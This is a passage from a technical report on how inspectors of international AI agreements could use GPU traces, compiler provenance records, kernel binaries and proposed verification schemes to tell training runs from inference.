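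This works only if every run launches the same kernels in the same order. If the number of launches differs, Operator Profiler logs a warning and leaves the counters out. If the number matches but the order differs, it could attach the wrong data without warning. A server that answers live requests won't repeat its launches exactly, and neither will a mixture-of-experts model if its router sends tokens to different experts. For these workloads, an inspector would have to ask the developer to replay a fixed set of inputs.

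An inspector who needs only operator names can avoid much of this trouble, because `torch.profiler` puts its tags and the kernels in one trace, so no matching between runs is needed. The extra runs are needed to collect the counters, which matter most when kernel names and shapes are missing.

### How much Operator Profiler could attribute

Chu and Li tested three workloads on one NVIDIA RTX PRO 6000 Blackwell card. Each test had two warm-up passes and two measured ones.

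| Workload | Input | Share of kernel time attributed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, with 12 layers | 4 texts of 128 tokens | 95–100% |
| Attention | 8 sequences of 512 tokens | 95–100% |
| LSTM, with 2 layers | 32 sequences of 128 steps | Less than 15% |

Inductor's fusion records typically contributed 5 to 15 percentage points of the total for compiled workloads. GPT-2's timings suggest that the figure isn't higher because most of the time goes to library kernels. Its GEMMs and attention kernels, which come from libraries, took 94 percent of the time, and layer normalization and small elementwise steps took the other 6 percent.

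That balance changes when the GEMMs get faster. Chu and Li also ran GPT-2 with 16-bit numbers, which cut the total kernel time from 7,313 to 4,161 microseconds. The share for normalization and small steps rose to 25 percent, partly because the 16-bit version needed 288 extra kernels to convert between number formats. Large models normally use 16-bit or smaller formats, so fusion records may account for more of their kernel time than in the 32-bit test.

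The LSTM (long short-term memory) is an older type of network that processes a sequence one step at a time. PyTorch's version calls compiled C++ code that TorchDynamo can't capture, so it has no fusion records. NVIDIA's cuDNN library ran the recurrent part with internal kernels that had no NVTX labels either. Few large models use LSTMs today, but Chu and Li expect similar problems when PyTorch's multi-head attention module runs through cuDNN. They expect 80 to 90 percent of kernel time to be unattributed in that case, which would affect the kind of model inspectors care about most.

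Operator Profiler lists the kernels it couldn't attribute to an operator, so an inspector can see how much time they took and ask the developer about the largest ones.

The percentages measure how much kernel time received a label, and Chu and Li don't report a separate check of how many labels were correct. All three workloads were forward passes, so the results don't help much with the question inspectors most want to answer. Inductor writes the same kind of comment for backward kernels, and the method should work on them too, but a training step on many chips would be a much harder test than GPT-2 on one card.

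The method also depends on the cooperation of whoever runs the program. In a post about Operator Profiler, Yotta Labs (2026), where Chu and Li work, criticizes an alternative that collects counters inside `torch.profiler`, because it can't map kernels back to operators in "a capture someone else took". Inspectors will often have to work from such captures. Operator Profiler can read saved Nsight Systems files, but this helps only if the developer turned on NVTX labels or kept the compiler's files.

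### Kernels replayed from a CUDA graph

The lack of operator labels in a CUDA graph replay can confuse even the developer. In *Autograd process isn't available when I profile via torch.profiler*, a thread on PyTorch's forum, a user had captured an entire training step, including the backward pass and the optimizer, as one graph. The backward pass disappeared from the CPU side of the profile. Another user replied that this was expected, because the CPU now launched the whole graph instead of launching kernels from a separate backward thread. So when a trace contains graph launches, a missing backward thread is not evidence of inference.

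To label kernels in a replay, Operator Profiler saves each kernel's attribution during the capture and applies the saved labels when it later finds a stretch of kernels with no NVTX ranges around them. This is reasonable because a replay runs the kernels that the program captured. But the tool must have been running during the capture, and Chu and Li don't report a separate test of this feature.

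PyTorch has since added a more direct method, *torch.cuda.graph_annotations.mark_kernels*. A developer labels part of the program during capture, and PyTorch attaches the label to every kernel, memory copy and memory fill in that part. By default, the label also covers the backward work that results from the forward operators in that part.

PyTorch stores the labels in a table keyed by graph node ID, as described in PyTorch's *torch.cuda.graph_annotations.get_kernel_annotations*. Profilers that use CUPTI attach the same ID to the kernel in the trace, so an inspector with both the table and the trace could match labels to kernels exactly, without counting launches or comparing times. The labels can also restore details about communication between chips that PyTorch says CUDA graphs drop. These are the type of collective, the message size and the chips involved, and they would help an inspector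 recognize a gradient exchange.

Several things have to be in place first:

- The developer needs PyTorch 2.15 or later and a recent NVIDIA driver.
- The program has to enable annotations when it captures the graph. Otherwise the labeling code does nothing.
- The table belongs to the running process, so the developer has to save it before the program ends.
- The profiler has to trace the graph kernel by kernel, because the record of a whole replay, described in NVIDIA's *CUpti_ActivityGraphTrace2*, leaves out the individual nodes.

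### Where information disappears during compilation

Some of the information is lost between stages even while the compiler is running. In June 2026, torch-spyre's *Provenance Audit* (2026) measured this loss in torch-spyre, the software that connects PyTorch to IBM's Spyre accelerator. The audit compiled a very small network with two linear layers and a ReLU between them, and checked at each stage which fields still had content.

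| Stage | Items | With a source line | With the original operator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graph from TorchDynamo | 3 nodes | 3 | Not yet recorded |
| Graph after decomposition | 7 nodes | 3 | 7 |
| Inductor's loops | 5 operations | 3 | 5, through links to the graph |
| Files for the chip | 5 files | 0 | 0 |

PyTorch first loses source lines when it decomposes each linear layer into a transposition, a matrix multiplication and a bias addition. The transposition keeps the source line, but the multiplication and the addition are new nodes that keep only the name of the operator they came from. The multiplications, which do nearly all the arithmetic in this network, therefore have no source line at this stage. The line becomes available again in the next stage, where Inductor groups each multiplication with its transposition, but the two bias additions remain without one.

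The original operator is preserved much better, although it can mislead. The network compiles into two kernels. The second performs only the final bias addition, but it is named `sdsc_fused_addmm_1` because the addition came from `aten.addmm`, which multiplies two matrices and adds a third array. An inspector who counted GEMMs by name would count one too many. Checking the graph after decomposition would correct the mistake, since the node there is a plain `aten.add`.

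The files for the chip contain memory addresses, loop sizes and the division of work among the chip's cores, but nothing about the source. According to the analysis accompanying torch-spyre's *Provenance Audit*, Spyre's part of the compiler discards provenance just before writing these files, because the data structure it fills in at that point has no field for provenance. The list of operators remains only in a comment in the code that runs on the host computer. The analysis recommends adding a debug handle like PyTorch's to fix this.

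The `from_node` field holds the chain of compiler steps that produced a node. In the audit, this field had content for 3 of the 7 nodes in a normal compilation and for all 7 with provenance tracking on.

The compiler's version also affects these records. Its developers had changed the code since an earlier run with the same network. That run produced seven loop operations instead of five, and one of the fields was empty for both matrix multiplications.

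The audit covers one tiny network on IBM's Spyre chip, so its numbers don't transfer directly to NVIDIA hardware. The last stage is specific to Spyre, but the stages up to Inductor's loops are part of PyTorch, so similar losses are likely there on any chip.

### What the records show about training

The audit didn't include a backward pass. Alam, Hossain and Ahmed (2026), in *DFIT*, examined compiler records from real training programs, although again not on GPUs. Their tool reads the files that compilers write for *dataflow accelerators*, chips that start each calculation when its inputs arrive instead of following a central stream of instructions. For a vision transformer, a type of image-recognition model, on a Cerebras chip, the training program contained 10,262 operators:

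| Phase | Operators |
|---|---|
| Forward pass | 1,003 |
| Backward pass | 1,506 |
| Optimizer | 6,330 |
| Metrics, such as accuracy | 1,423 |

More than three-quarters of the program belongs to the backward pass and the optimizer, so an inspector with this list could not mistake it for inference. When Alam and colleagues compiled the same model for inference, it had 810 operators.

Source lines are a much weaker guide to the phase. All 810 operators in the inference program led back to a line of the model's code, but only 998 of the 10,262 in the training program did. The compiler generated the rest when it differentiated the model and expanded the optimizer, though these operators keep the path of the module they belong to. An inspector who asked only for source lines would therefore learn least about the operators that distinguish training from inference, and should ask for the graphs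 as well. A missing line also doesn't prove that an operator comes from training, since torch-spyre found several missing in a plain forward pass.

Compiler records also exist before a program runs. Three of the seven Cerebras training runs stopped early and produced no performance summary, but their compiled graphs were complete. An inspector could in principle review such a graph before a large run starts and use it later to interpret the trace.

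But some compilers record very little. The compiler for Google's Edge TPU, a small chip for on-device inference, reports operator types without linking them to the source, and the chip then runs the whole model as a single fused operator. Alam and colleagues say their tool can't recover details that a compiler doesn't expose. They also couldn't independently check the attributions they did get, because none of the chip makers publishes the correct ones.

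### Why the request has to come before the run

A trace usually doesn't contain enough information to rebuild a missing record, since even a descriptive kernel name can fit several different calculations. For example, torch-spyre's *Trace Analysis* documents a known fault in IBM's tool for post-processing PyTorch traces. The log file that should supply information missing from the trace can end up empty, and the tool then outputs only what was in the original trace.

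If the developer didn't turn on provenance tracking, the next best source is the comments in Inductor's cache, as long as nobody has cleared it. The comments lack source lines and links between graphs, but they are enough to replace an uninformative kernel name.

Failing that, the developer can recompile the model with tracking on. They should use the same software version as before, because the records and sometimes the kernels change between versions. The compiler could also reuse old cached results instead of redoing the work. The commands in torch-spyre's *Inductor Debug Artifacts* for saving a full set of debug files include a setting that turns off PyTorch's caches, which forces a full recompilation.

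But a repeated max-autotune search may choose different kernels, so the new records might not describe some of the kernels in the old trace. Tracking during the original compilation avoids this problem. It happens while the compiler generates code, so it should have little effect on kernel speed. A developer who knows in advance that an inspector will want the records only has to set two variables.

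## Reading the compiled kernel itself

When a developer kept no compiler records and can't recompile the model, an inspector's one remaining source is the compiled code itself. A chip can't run a kernel without it, so every launch in a trace has a corresponding GPU binary. The binary shows a kernel's arithmetic in far more detail than the kernel's name does, but often doesn't show what the arithmetic is for.

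### From source code to machine code

NVIDIA's compiler translates a CUDA C++ kernel in two main stages. It first produces *PTX* (Parallel Thread Execution), an assembly language that works across chip generations. Zhao, Pu and colleagues (2026) explain in *CuLifter* that PTX still records the type of each value and the structure of loops and branches. The second stage produces *SASS*, the machine code for one generation of chips, and discards much of that information.

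Triton reaches PTX through intermediate languages of its own. It saves the output of each stage in a cache folder:

| File | Contents |
|---|---|
| `.ttir` | The kernel as operations on whole tiles |
| `.ttgir` | The same program after Triton has divided the tiles among threads |
| `.llir` | Code for the LLVM compiler toolkit |
| `.ptx` | PTX |
| `.cubin` | The finished binary, with the SASS |
| `.json` | Settings such as the kernel's name and its shared memory |

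The `.ttir` file represents the multiplication of two tiles as a single `tt.dot` operation, so an inspector who obtains the whole cache should start there. The kernel is harder to read from the cubin alone.

NVIDIA's *CUDA Binary Utilities* defines a cubin as an ELF file (the usual format for Linux programs) that contains executable code, symbols such as kernel names, and debugging information. By default, NVIDIA's compiler embeds cubins in the ordinary program file, and an inspector can extract them with `cuobjdump`.

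### Capturing binaries as they load

Kernels that Triton or XLA generates while the program runs aren't in the program file, so they can't be extracted from it. A profiler can instead copy them when the program loads them. CUPTI can notify the profiler each time the program loads a *module*, a unit of compiled code that may contain several kernels. According to NVIDIA's *CUpti_ModuleResourceData*, the notification includes the module's ID, the size of the cubin and a pointer to the cubin. The pointer is valid only until the profiler finishes handling the notification, so the profiler has to copy the cubin before then.

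An ordinary trace won't include these copies of the compiled kernel. NVIDIA's *CUpti_ActivityModule* describes a record type for them, but CUPTI never fills it in, so each profiler's developers have to do that themselves. The profiler must also be running when the module loads, which may be weeks before an inspector arrives if the job is long.

A profiler can normally use a kernel's name to match its launches to the right binary. If every kernel is named `triton_`, the profiler also has to record which loaded function each launch call refers to.

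### What disassembly shows

NVIDIA's `nvdisasm` turns SASS, the machine code its GPUs run, into readable text. *Learning Exact NVIDIA SASS Encoders with 𝔽₂ Linear Algebra* (2026) presents a tool that turns such text back into SASS, which NVIDIA doesn't publicly offer for recent data-center chips. The tool reproduced 3.41 billion bytes of machine code exactly, which suggests that the text omits little of what the chip executes.

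Some instructions are easy to interpret. These are from Hopper, the H100's generation, and other generations use some different ones:

| Instruction | What it does | What it suggests |
|---|---|---|
| `HGMMA`, `HMMA` | Multiplies small matrices on the specialized matrix units | A GEMM, convolution or attention |
| `LDG`, `STG` | Reads or writes the GPU's main memory | How many arrays the kernel uses |
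| `MUFU.EX2` | Raises 2 to a power | Softmax or a sigmoid |
| `MUFU.RSQ` | Computes one divided by a square root | Normalization |
| `SHFL` | Passes values between threads | A sum or maximum over many elements |

The suffix of a matrix instruction gives its size and number format. A jump back to an earlier instruction marks a loop.

The machine code is enough to tell AMD's fused SwiGLU kernel from an ordinary multiplication of two arrays, even without the kernel's name. SwiGLU uses SiLU, which needs a sigmoid, 1 / (1 + e^−z), so the fused kernel's machine code should contain an exponential and a reciprocal, which an ordinary multiplication doesn't need.

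Disassembly can also expose training directly. Apart from a small correction in early steps, Adam updates a weight *w* from its gradient *g* like this:

m ← β₁·m + (1 − β₁)·g

v ← β₂·v + (1 − β₂)·g²

w ← w − η·m / (√v + ε)

Here *m* and *v* are the two running averages, η is the learning rate, the βs control how quickly the averages change, and ε prevents division by zero. A kernel that reads four arrays, does this arithmetic and writes three of them back is almost certainly an optimizer, whatever its name.

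Fused attention kernels are also recognizable. The forward pass needs two matrix products, one to compare queries with keys and one to combine the values. FlashAttention's backward pass needs five, because it recomputes the comparison and calculates four gradients. An inspector could tell the forward and backward kernels apart by tracing which data goes into each group of matrix instructions.

### What depends on the data passed in

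A plain GEMM kernel is much less informative. It multiplies whatever two matrices the program gives it, so the same binary can serve a forward pass in one launch and a backward pass in the next. The program supplies the matrix addresses, and often the dimensions, as arguments at launch, and these appear in the SASS only as reads from a reserved area of memory.

The amount of arithmetic can be missing from the binary for the same reason. One `HGMMA.64x128x16` instruction performs 2 × 64 × 128 × 16 = 262,144 operations. A GEMM with 8,192 tokens, 4,096 input features and 4,096 output features needs about 2.75 × 10^11 operations, so the chip executes that instruction 1,048,576 times. The binary contains only a few copies of it, inside a loop whose iteration count may depend on an argument.

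A profiler that intercepts launch calls can save the arguments too. An inspector could use the dimensions to look for GEMMs that sum over tokens, and the addresses to see how the kernels connect. If one kernel writes an array, an Adam kernel reads it as the gradient, and the next forward pass uses the updated weights, the program is training. But PyTorch reuses memory for different arrays, so a matching address shows a connection only if nothing else has overwritten the data in between.

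A megakernel's binary can also be an incomplete record of the workload. In a design like Cohere's, the binary contains the code for all 16 operations, but the order of tasks and the number of layers are in a separate list in GPU memory. The binary can still reveal more than the trace. A megakernel for a whole training step would have to contain the weight-update code, which a single line in a trace wouldn't show.

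### Turning SASS into code that tools can analyze

Real kernels are too long to read line by line. The 63 FlashAttention kernels that Zhao and colleagues collected average more than 110,000 instructions each. SASS can also mislead a reader, because the compiler sometimes uses an instruction for an unexpected purpose. In one of their examples, a floating-point instruction with the constant 0.0000002384 simply stores the integer 4.

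Zhao and colleagues' tool, CuLifter, translates SASS into LLVM's intermediate language, which existing software can analyze. This is difficult mainly because SASS keeps integers, floating-point numbers and memory addresses in the same registers without labeling them. CuLifter infers the types from instructions that accept only one type, then follows each value through the program. Where two uses conflict, it adds an explicit conversion. With this step, all 229 benchmark programs ran correctly, compared with only 30 without it.

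Zhao and colleagues tested CuLifter on 11,977 Hopper kernels, most of them from NVIDIA's closed cuBLAS and cuDNN libraries. It produced valid code for every one, in less than five hours on a single CPU core. They could check 3,584 kernels by running the translated code on a CPU, and 3,452 of those (96.3 percent) gave the right output. The collection includes FlashAttention kernels for both the forward and backward passes, so CuLifter can translate at least some code that training uses. But its output is low-level code, with no operator names and no indication of the training phase.

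An inspector can also test a guess without reading the code, by running a kernel on chosen inputs and comparing the output with that of a candidate function such as SiLU(a)·b. Zhao and colleagues ran the closed-library kernels on made-up inputs to get reference answers, but they could not test about 70 percent of the full collection because the kernels had no identifiable output array or crashed on the inputs. Using arguments saved from a real launch would probably help.

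### Decompilers for neural networks

Security researchers have recovered whole models from compiled programs, usually to show that someone could steal a model from a device. They have worked mainly with TVM and Glow, two open-source compilers that can turn a neural network into a standalone program.

*DnD* (Wu, Kim and colleagues, 2022) uses *symbolic execution*, which runs a program on algebraic symbols instead of numbers, so each function's output becomes a formula. DnD then matches the formulas to known operators. The method was slow, and its tests covered only three small models.

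*Decompiling x86 Deep Neural Network Executables* (Liu, Yuan and colleagues, 2022) presents BTD, a decompiler that added support for the fused operators that optimizing compilers produce. A classifier first labels each function with its operators. BTD then runs the program to see how the functions connect, and uses symbolic execution to recover dimensions and weights. It processed 65 programs in 60 hours with few errors, and its classifier identified every operator correctly in the programs compiled with Glow.

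That accuracy dropped in a later test. Li, Meng and colleagues (2025) found in *NeuroDeX* that 58 percent of BTD's training data for TVM and 18 percent for Glow also appeared in its test data. After they removed the overlap and retrained the classifier, its average accuracy was between 55 and 80 percent, depending on the compiler version.

NeuroDeX uses a general-purpose language model to identify operators from decompiled code. It also monitors the program as it runs to work out which operators the compiler fused. Constants can help identify an operator. For example, repeated multiplication by 0.020408, or 1/49, suggests an average over a 7 × 7 window. The language model sometimes misinterpreted these constants, once reading 1/169 as a window of 17 instead of 13.

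*NeuroScope* (2025), by Wu, Zou and colleagues, infers each operator from its input and output values rather than its code. It works with a wider range of compilers, but recognizes only 12 types of operator and doesn't support transformer blocks, the main component of large language models.

| Tool | Compilers | Processors | Operators identified correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| DnD | TVM, Glow | Several types of CPU | Not comparable; three small models |
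| BTD | TVM, Glow, NNFusion | x86 CPUs | 55–80% in the retest (TVM and Glow) |
| NeuroScope | Device makers' own tools | CPUs in small devices | 96–99% |
| NeuroDeX | TVM, Glow | x86 and Arm CPUs | 99.2% (TVM), 97.6% (Glow) |

All four tools recover inference programs that run on CPUs, and none handles GPU training code. The programs are mostly image-recognition models much smaller than today's language models. NeuroScope can analyze a device with an AI accelerator only by forcing the model to run on the CPU. Wu, Zou and colleagues say this fails for TensorRT on NVIDIA's Jetson boards because TensorRT can't fall back to the CPU.

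Liu, Yuan and colleagues left out GPUs because they lacked good tools for analyzing GPU code, a gap that CuLifter partly fills. They expected standalone CPU programs to be harder to analyze, since TVM's GPU output includes a separate library with detailed information about the model. In PyTorch, by contrast, the CPU program determines the order of the kernels, so an inspector would need the trace as well as the binaries to reconstruct a training step.

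A language model could plausibly interpret CuLifter's output, much as one interprets decompiled CPU code in NeuroDeX. NeuroDeX mainly used GPT-4o, and current models are much better at understanding code. But an inspector would want this tested on kernels whose function is known, including backward-pass kernels, before relying on the model's labels.

### Recognizing a kernel by its hash

Once an inspector has worked out what a kernel does, they can store a description with the binary's *hash*, or digital fingerprint, and look it up when the same binary appears again. Two different files practically never share a hash. NVIDIA's *CUPTI PC Sampling API* already supports something similar by letting a profiler supply its own method for computing a checksum of each loaded module.

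The inspector would avoid many false differences between kernels by hashing only the executable code in a cubin instead of the whole file. The file also contains the kernel's name and perhaps debugging information, so renaming a kernel changes the file's hash even if every instruction stays the same. This can happen with Inductor, which numbers identical calculations separately.

Hash lists work best for libraries that ship as precompiled binaries. Zhao and colleagues' collection contains 4,137 cuBLAS kernels for Hopper. An inspector could hash such a set once for each release and use the list at every company that installed that release. These libraries often perform most of a model's arithmetic, so the list could cover a large share of the chip's time, though it wouldn't distinguish forward GEMMs from backward ones.

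Generated kernels are much harder to list, for several reasons:

- Just-in-time compilers can build array sizes and other details of a particular model into the code, so a small change to the model may produce new binaries.
- Autotuning may choose a different version of a kernel on another chip, and the rejected versions also load during the search.
- A new release of Triton, XLA or NVIDIA's compiler can generate different instructions from the same source. If a program ships PTX, the graphics driver does the final compilation, so even a driver update can change the SASS.

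A model with 50 generated kernels and 10 candidate versions of each, compiled for three chip generations with four compiler releases, could produce 6,000 binaries (50 × 10 × 3 × 4). Compiled code for the same operation can differ greatly, as Liu, Yuan and colleagues found when they compared four CPU versions of one convolution from an image model. Glow's code had many interconnected branches, TVM's was simpler with optimization on than off, and NNFusion's was little more than a jump to a library routine.

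Hashes of generated kernels are still useful within a single job, because a training run or inference server repeats the same kernels for days or weeks. After examining the initial kernels, an inspector could have the monitoring software report only new hashes. Some new hashes would have ordinary causes, such as PyTorch recompiling the model for a new input size, so the inspector would need to examine the kernel before concluding that the workload has changed.

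## What inspectors would have to request besides traces

The files that explain an unfamiliar kernel belong to the developer, and inspectors can read them only if an agreement gives them that right. Requesting every file would expose the developer's most valuable secrets, because the most useful files contain them. Inspectors also need assurance that a file describes the kernels that ran, because developers often change and recompile their programs.

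### Five levels of access

The table compares five requests, starting with the least intrusive.

| Access | What it settles | What it leaves open | Secrets it exposes | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trace alone | Whether the chip is training, if the sample includes a recognizable backward pass and weight update | The purpose of kernels with generic or private names | Number of layers, speed, names of private kernels | Some slowdown and storage |
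| Trace with descriptive names and shapes | The operators in most generated kernels, and which GEMMs sum over tokens | Private kernels and megakernels | Layer and batch sizes | A few settings, a recompilation and a short run without CUDA graphs |
| Trace with provenance records and intermediate graphs | Which generated kernels compute gradients or update weights, and how they connect | The contents of hand-written kernels | Nearly the whole architecture, plus source file names | Little, if the developer turns the records on before compiling |
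| GPU binaries | What arithmetic a kernel can do, and whether an inspector has seen it before | What data it received, and often why | Optimization techniques | Capture when the program loads, then expert analysis |
| Source code with a supervised rebuild | What the program does, and whether it compiles to the kernels that ran | Whether the program ran on the declared weights and data | Training methods and unreleased ideas | Days of engineers' time, a secure room and matching chips |

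The second request strikes the best balance between evidence and disclosure. It lets an inspector look for weight gradients, the strongest evidence of training in a trace, and the main secret it exposes is layer sizes. Companies that publish their models' weights have already revealed those sizes.

Since provenance records can be impossible to recover later, an agreement could require developers to keep them for every large job, even if nobody plans to read them. The developer could store the files and give inspectors only the hashes. If a question came up months later, the inspectors could use the hashes to check that the developer hadn't changed the files since the run.

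An inspector doesn't have to go through the levels in order. A graph normally shows a hand-written kernel as a single step, so an inspector interested in one private kernel would learn more from the kernel's binary than from the graph.

None of these requests requires new chips. By contrast, Ansari cites an estimate that secure meters built into chips would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to become widespread enough.

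### Tying the records to the kernels that ran

A graph or a source file is evidence of a chip's work only if someone can show that it produced the kernels in the trace. This is the *binding problem*, and it arises even with an honest developer, who might hand over last week's version by mistake. Baker and colleagues list it as an unsolved problem. They suggest that an inspector could predict the kernels from the code, using a compiler that both sides trust, or try to reconstruct the code from the kernels.

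The first approach follows a chain from source to graph to binary to launch, and each link needs its own check.

To check that the recorded graph came from the source code, an inspector can watch the developer compile the program and compare the new graph with the recorded one. PyTorch and XLA are open source, so the inspector can bring a copy of the compiler instead of trusting the developer's. The compilation must use the original input sizes and configuration files, because both can change the graph. The comparison should ignore automatically assigned names and numbers.

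An inspector could check that a binary came from a given graph by rebuilding the kernel and comparing its hash with the original's. This requires a *reproducible build*, in which the same source, tools and settings produce identical files. Autotuning makes builds non-reproducible unless the developer saves the compiler's choices, as with TensorRT's timing cache.

If nobody saved them, the inspector could compile every candidate and check whether the original binary is among them. Of the 6,000 possible binaries in the earlier example, only 500 belong to any one chip generation and compiler release. It doesn't matter which candidate won, since they all do the same calculation.

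In a supervised rebuild, the compiler could return the old binary from its cache without compiling anything, and the inspector would then be comparing that binary with itself. The developer should therefore save a copy of the caches as evidence and empty them before the rebuild starts.

Finally, the inspector needs to know which launches used each binary. A profiler can hash each binary as the program loads it and record the launches that use it. That is enough if the inspector trusts the profiler. Otherwise, the chip could provide *attestation*, a statement about the software it is running, signed with a key that the chip's owner can't read. Baker and colleagues would combine this with *secure boot*, which prevents a chip from running unapproved system software. But they doubt that current chips are secure enough, citing Intel's count of 55 vulnerabilities found in 2024 in its own and AMD's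 technologies of this kind.

They also discuss devices that would copy data, including kernels, entering and leaving a chip. Such a device could fill a one-terabyte drive in ten seconds or less, so it would have to keep only random samples.

Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, suggests another option, in which a server that the inspectors trust checks and signs code before the chip will run it. With compilers that generate kernels at runtime, a new input size could trigger a recompilation, and the program would have to wait for a signature. Developers could reduce these delays by compiling for the sizes they expect in advance.

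### Checking results instead of code

An inspector can avoid part of the chain by re-running a sample of the work. For a single kernel, this means saving the inputs and outputs of some launches and repeating the calculation on a trusted chip. If a share *q* of the launches don't match the developer's description, the chance that *n* random checks include at least one of them is

1 − (1 − q)^n

With *q* at 1 percent, 300 checks give a 95 percent chance.

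For training, Shavit describes a method from research on *proof of learning*. The developer saves the model's weights at regular intervals. The inspector starts from one saved set, W_i, repeats the next *k* training steps with the same data, and compares the result W′ with the developer's next saved set:

‖W_{i+k} − W′_{i+k}‖ < ε

The tolerance ε allows for small random differences between runs. Compilation can add to these differences, because a fused kernel may round intermediate results at different points than the kernels it replaced. An inspector who repeats a compiled run in eager mode may therefore need a larger tolerance, which makes the check less sensitive.

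Baker and colleagues also propose that inspectors check the structure of training code. The developer would divide it into functions that correspond to two equations:

g_i = ∇_W L(f_{W_i}(X_i))

W_{i+1} = W_i + u(g_1, …, g_i)

The first function computes the gradient g_i of the loss L for a batch of data X_i. The second changes the weights using an update rule *u*. The inspector would connect the two functions and prevent them from exchanging anything else.

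Optimized code often can't meet this requirement. XLA may compile both equations into one program and merge the update with the backward pass. Baker and colleagues say developers may need to submit two versions of their code, one easy to check and one that runs at the original speed, so that inspectors can compare their outputs. An eager version of the model would be a natural choice for the easy-to-check version.

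This seems the most practical way around the binding problem, because nobody has to interpret the fused kernels. But matching outputs don't show that the fast version did no extra work, so the inspector would also have to compare its running time on a trusted machine with the times in the trace.

### Protecting the developer's secrets

An FX graph or HLO file shows the size of every layer, the order of the operations and any unusual components. A competitor could use it to copy most of the architecture. Training source code can also reveal how a company mixes its data or scores answers in reinforcement learning. Under an international agreement, the inspectors might work for a rival government. Shavit says that showing inspectors source code directly "may be unacceptable", and warns that very strict verification can make states less likely to comply.

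One answer is to let inspectors read the files only at the developer's site. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would give staff of the agreement's technical body supervised access to training data, with a log of what they open. They couldn't take data or storage devices away. These rules protect large files, such as weights and datasets, much better than ideas, because a description of an architecture can fit on one page and an inspector can remember it after leaving.

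Automated checks can keep the files from human readers altogether. Shavit describes a *trusted cluster*, as do Baker and colleagues. This is a small group of chips that both sides have secured. The developer controls what information leaves, while the inspectors make sure the chips run the agreed tests. In Shavit's version, the developer first gives the inspectors only hashes of the training records, then later loads the records into the cluster, which checks them against the hashes and reports whether they pass. For compiled code, the cluster could also rebuild the model, look for its kernels in the trace and search the graph for weight updates.

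Someone has to write these tests in advance and may not anticipate a new private kernel. A human auditor could investigate further but would learn more secrets in the process. Baker and colleagues suggest using AI agents as auditors, because the developer could have the agents' memory erased afterward. In 2025, the researchers were unsure when agents would be capable and reliable enough. Agents have become much better at software work since then, but inspectors would still need evidence that the agents interpret compiled kernels correctly.

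*Confidential computing* is similar but relies on features built into the chip. Each side encrypts its data so that only an agreed program can use it, and the chip signs the result. The UK AI Security Institute has tried this for safety evaluations with Anthropic and the nonprofit OpenMined. Baker and colleagues expect existing versions to have exploitable flaws, so a trusted cluster may be safer for now. However, Shavit expects that it will be difficult to keep such a cluster compatible with developers' systems.

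### Traces designed for sharing

AI companies already have a commercial reason to describe their workloads without giving away their models, because chip designers who know what the companies run can design faster chips for them. *Chakra Comes of Age* (2026) presents a format for this purpose from the industry consortium MLCommons. A Chakra execution trace is a graph of a workload's computation, memory use and communication, with timings and dependencies. It leaves out the weights, datasets and source code.

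Meta and Georgia Tech started the Chakra project in 2023, according to August 2026 slides by Constantin and Mihailescu. *MLCommons Chakra* lists NVIDIA and AMD among the companies involved, so the format wouldn't be new to the industry that inspectors would deal with.

The dependencies would be especially useful to an inspector because an ordinary GPU trace shows that one kernel ran after another, while a Chakra trace can show that the second used the first one's output. An inspector could then follow a gradient to the weight update that uses it. Such records can also contain enough detail to replay the workload. *Mystique* (2023) describes reproducing a workload's execution behavior from a record of PyTorch's calls to low-level operators. An inspector could run the replay on a trusted machine and compare its timings with those in the original trace.

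Compiled models are a weak point for Chakra traces. *Flint* (2026) explains that Chakra combines measurements from Kineto, the library behind `torch.profiler`, with PyTorch's own record of which operators depend on which. PyTorch doesn't dispatch the operators inside a fused kernel, so that record can't list them individually. A 2024 tutorial from ASTRA-sim, a simulator project that uses Chakra, described trace collection as working for PyTorch's eager mode. The tutorial also showed where developers could capture a graph during compilation, before or after optimization. Compiler graphs could fill the gap if developers exported them.

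A Chakra trace still reveals part of the architecture, because an accurate replay needs the sizes of the operations. The developer could disguise some details, but each change would make the trace less useful as evidence. The developer would still have to show that the trace came from the run in question.

### What existing proposals would let inspectors see

Published proposals for verifying AI agreements differ widely in how much inspectors would see. One of the more private proposals, *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), describes chips that would sign measurements of their own activity and let developers prove facts about a workload without revealing the code or data.

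| Proposal | What inspectors would see | How it treats compiled code |
|---|---|---|
| Shavit | Hashes of saved weights and training records, and the results of checks in a trusted cluster | Suggests saving it and matching it to source, or signing it before it runs |
| Baker and colleagues | Results of tests on declared weights, data and code, possibly with a few further details | Identifies the matching problem and outlines two approaches |
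| Scher and colleagues | All code and data for training runs above 10^22 FLOP | The articles on training and chip use don't mention it |
| O'Gara and colleagues | Signed measurements, the type of workload and the results of specific checks | The description of these checks doesn't mention it |

Under Shavit's proposal, the chip's firmware would occasionally save the part of the model in its memory. Different programs store weights in different places, so Shavit suggests saving the compiled code as well. Inspectors could then match it to the source and work out which part of memory holds the weights. Standard libraries could also make their memory use easier to check. The proposal doesn't discuss how fusion or autotuning would affect the matching.

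The number of cases could be manageable. Shavit calculates that inspectors would need to examine 771 chips a year to have a 90 percent chance of catching a run of about 10^25 FLOP within 30 days of its end. Shavit assumes the developer owns 100,000 chips and each saves its weights once every ten days on average. Many of the sampled chips would probably be running the same compiled code, so inspectors wouldn't need to match 771 different programs.

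Scher and colleagues give inspectors the broadest access, but "all training code" could mean different things to different developers. A company might hand over its Python files and leave out the compiler settings, software versions and private kernels needed to reproduce the binaries. The technical body can request additional documents, so it could ask for these without a change to the treaty. It would also approve a list of small changes that the developer may make during training, and routine recompilation should probably be on that list.

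The duty to provide code applies only to training runs. For a cluster that the owner says is doing inference, the draft relies on declared workloads, re-runs, sensors and resident inspectors. The draft's list of methods is open-ended, so the technical body could add compiler records and binaries. Otherwise, inspectors could have the least access to code at the clusters where they need to rule out undeclared training.

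*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) discusses ways to rely less on code. Inspectors could have temporary access to the code while they record examples of each workload, then use those examples to recognize the workloads later. Or an agreement could limit the connections between groups of chips. In one example, 128 chips have fast connections to each other but a very slow one to the outside. The slow connection can carry text but not the gradients that a large training run needs to exchange. An unexplained kernel in such a group would matter less, although the group could still train a smaller model by itself.

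### A worked inspection

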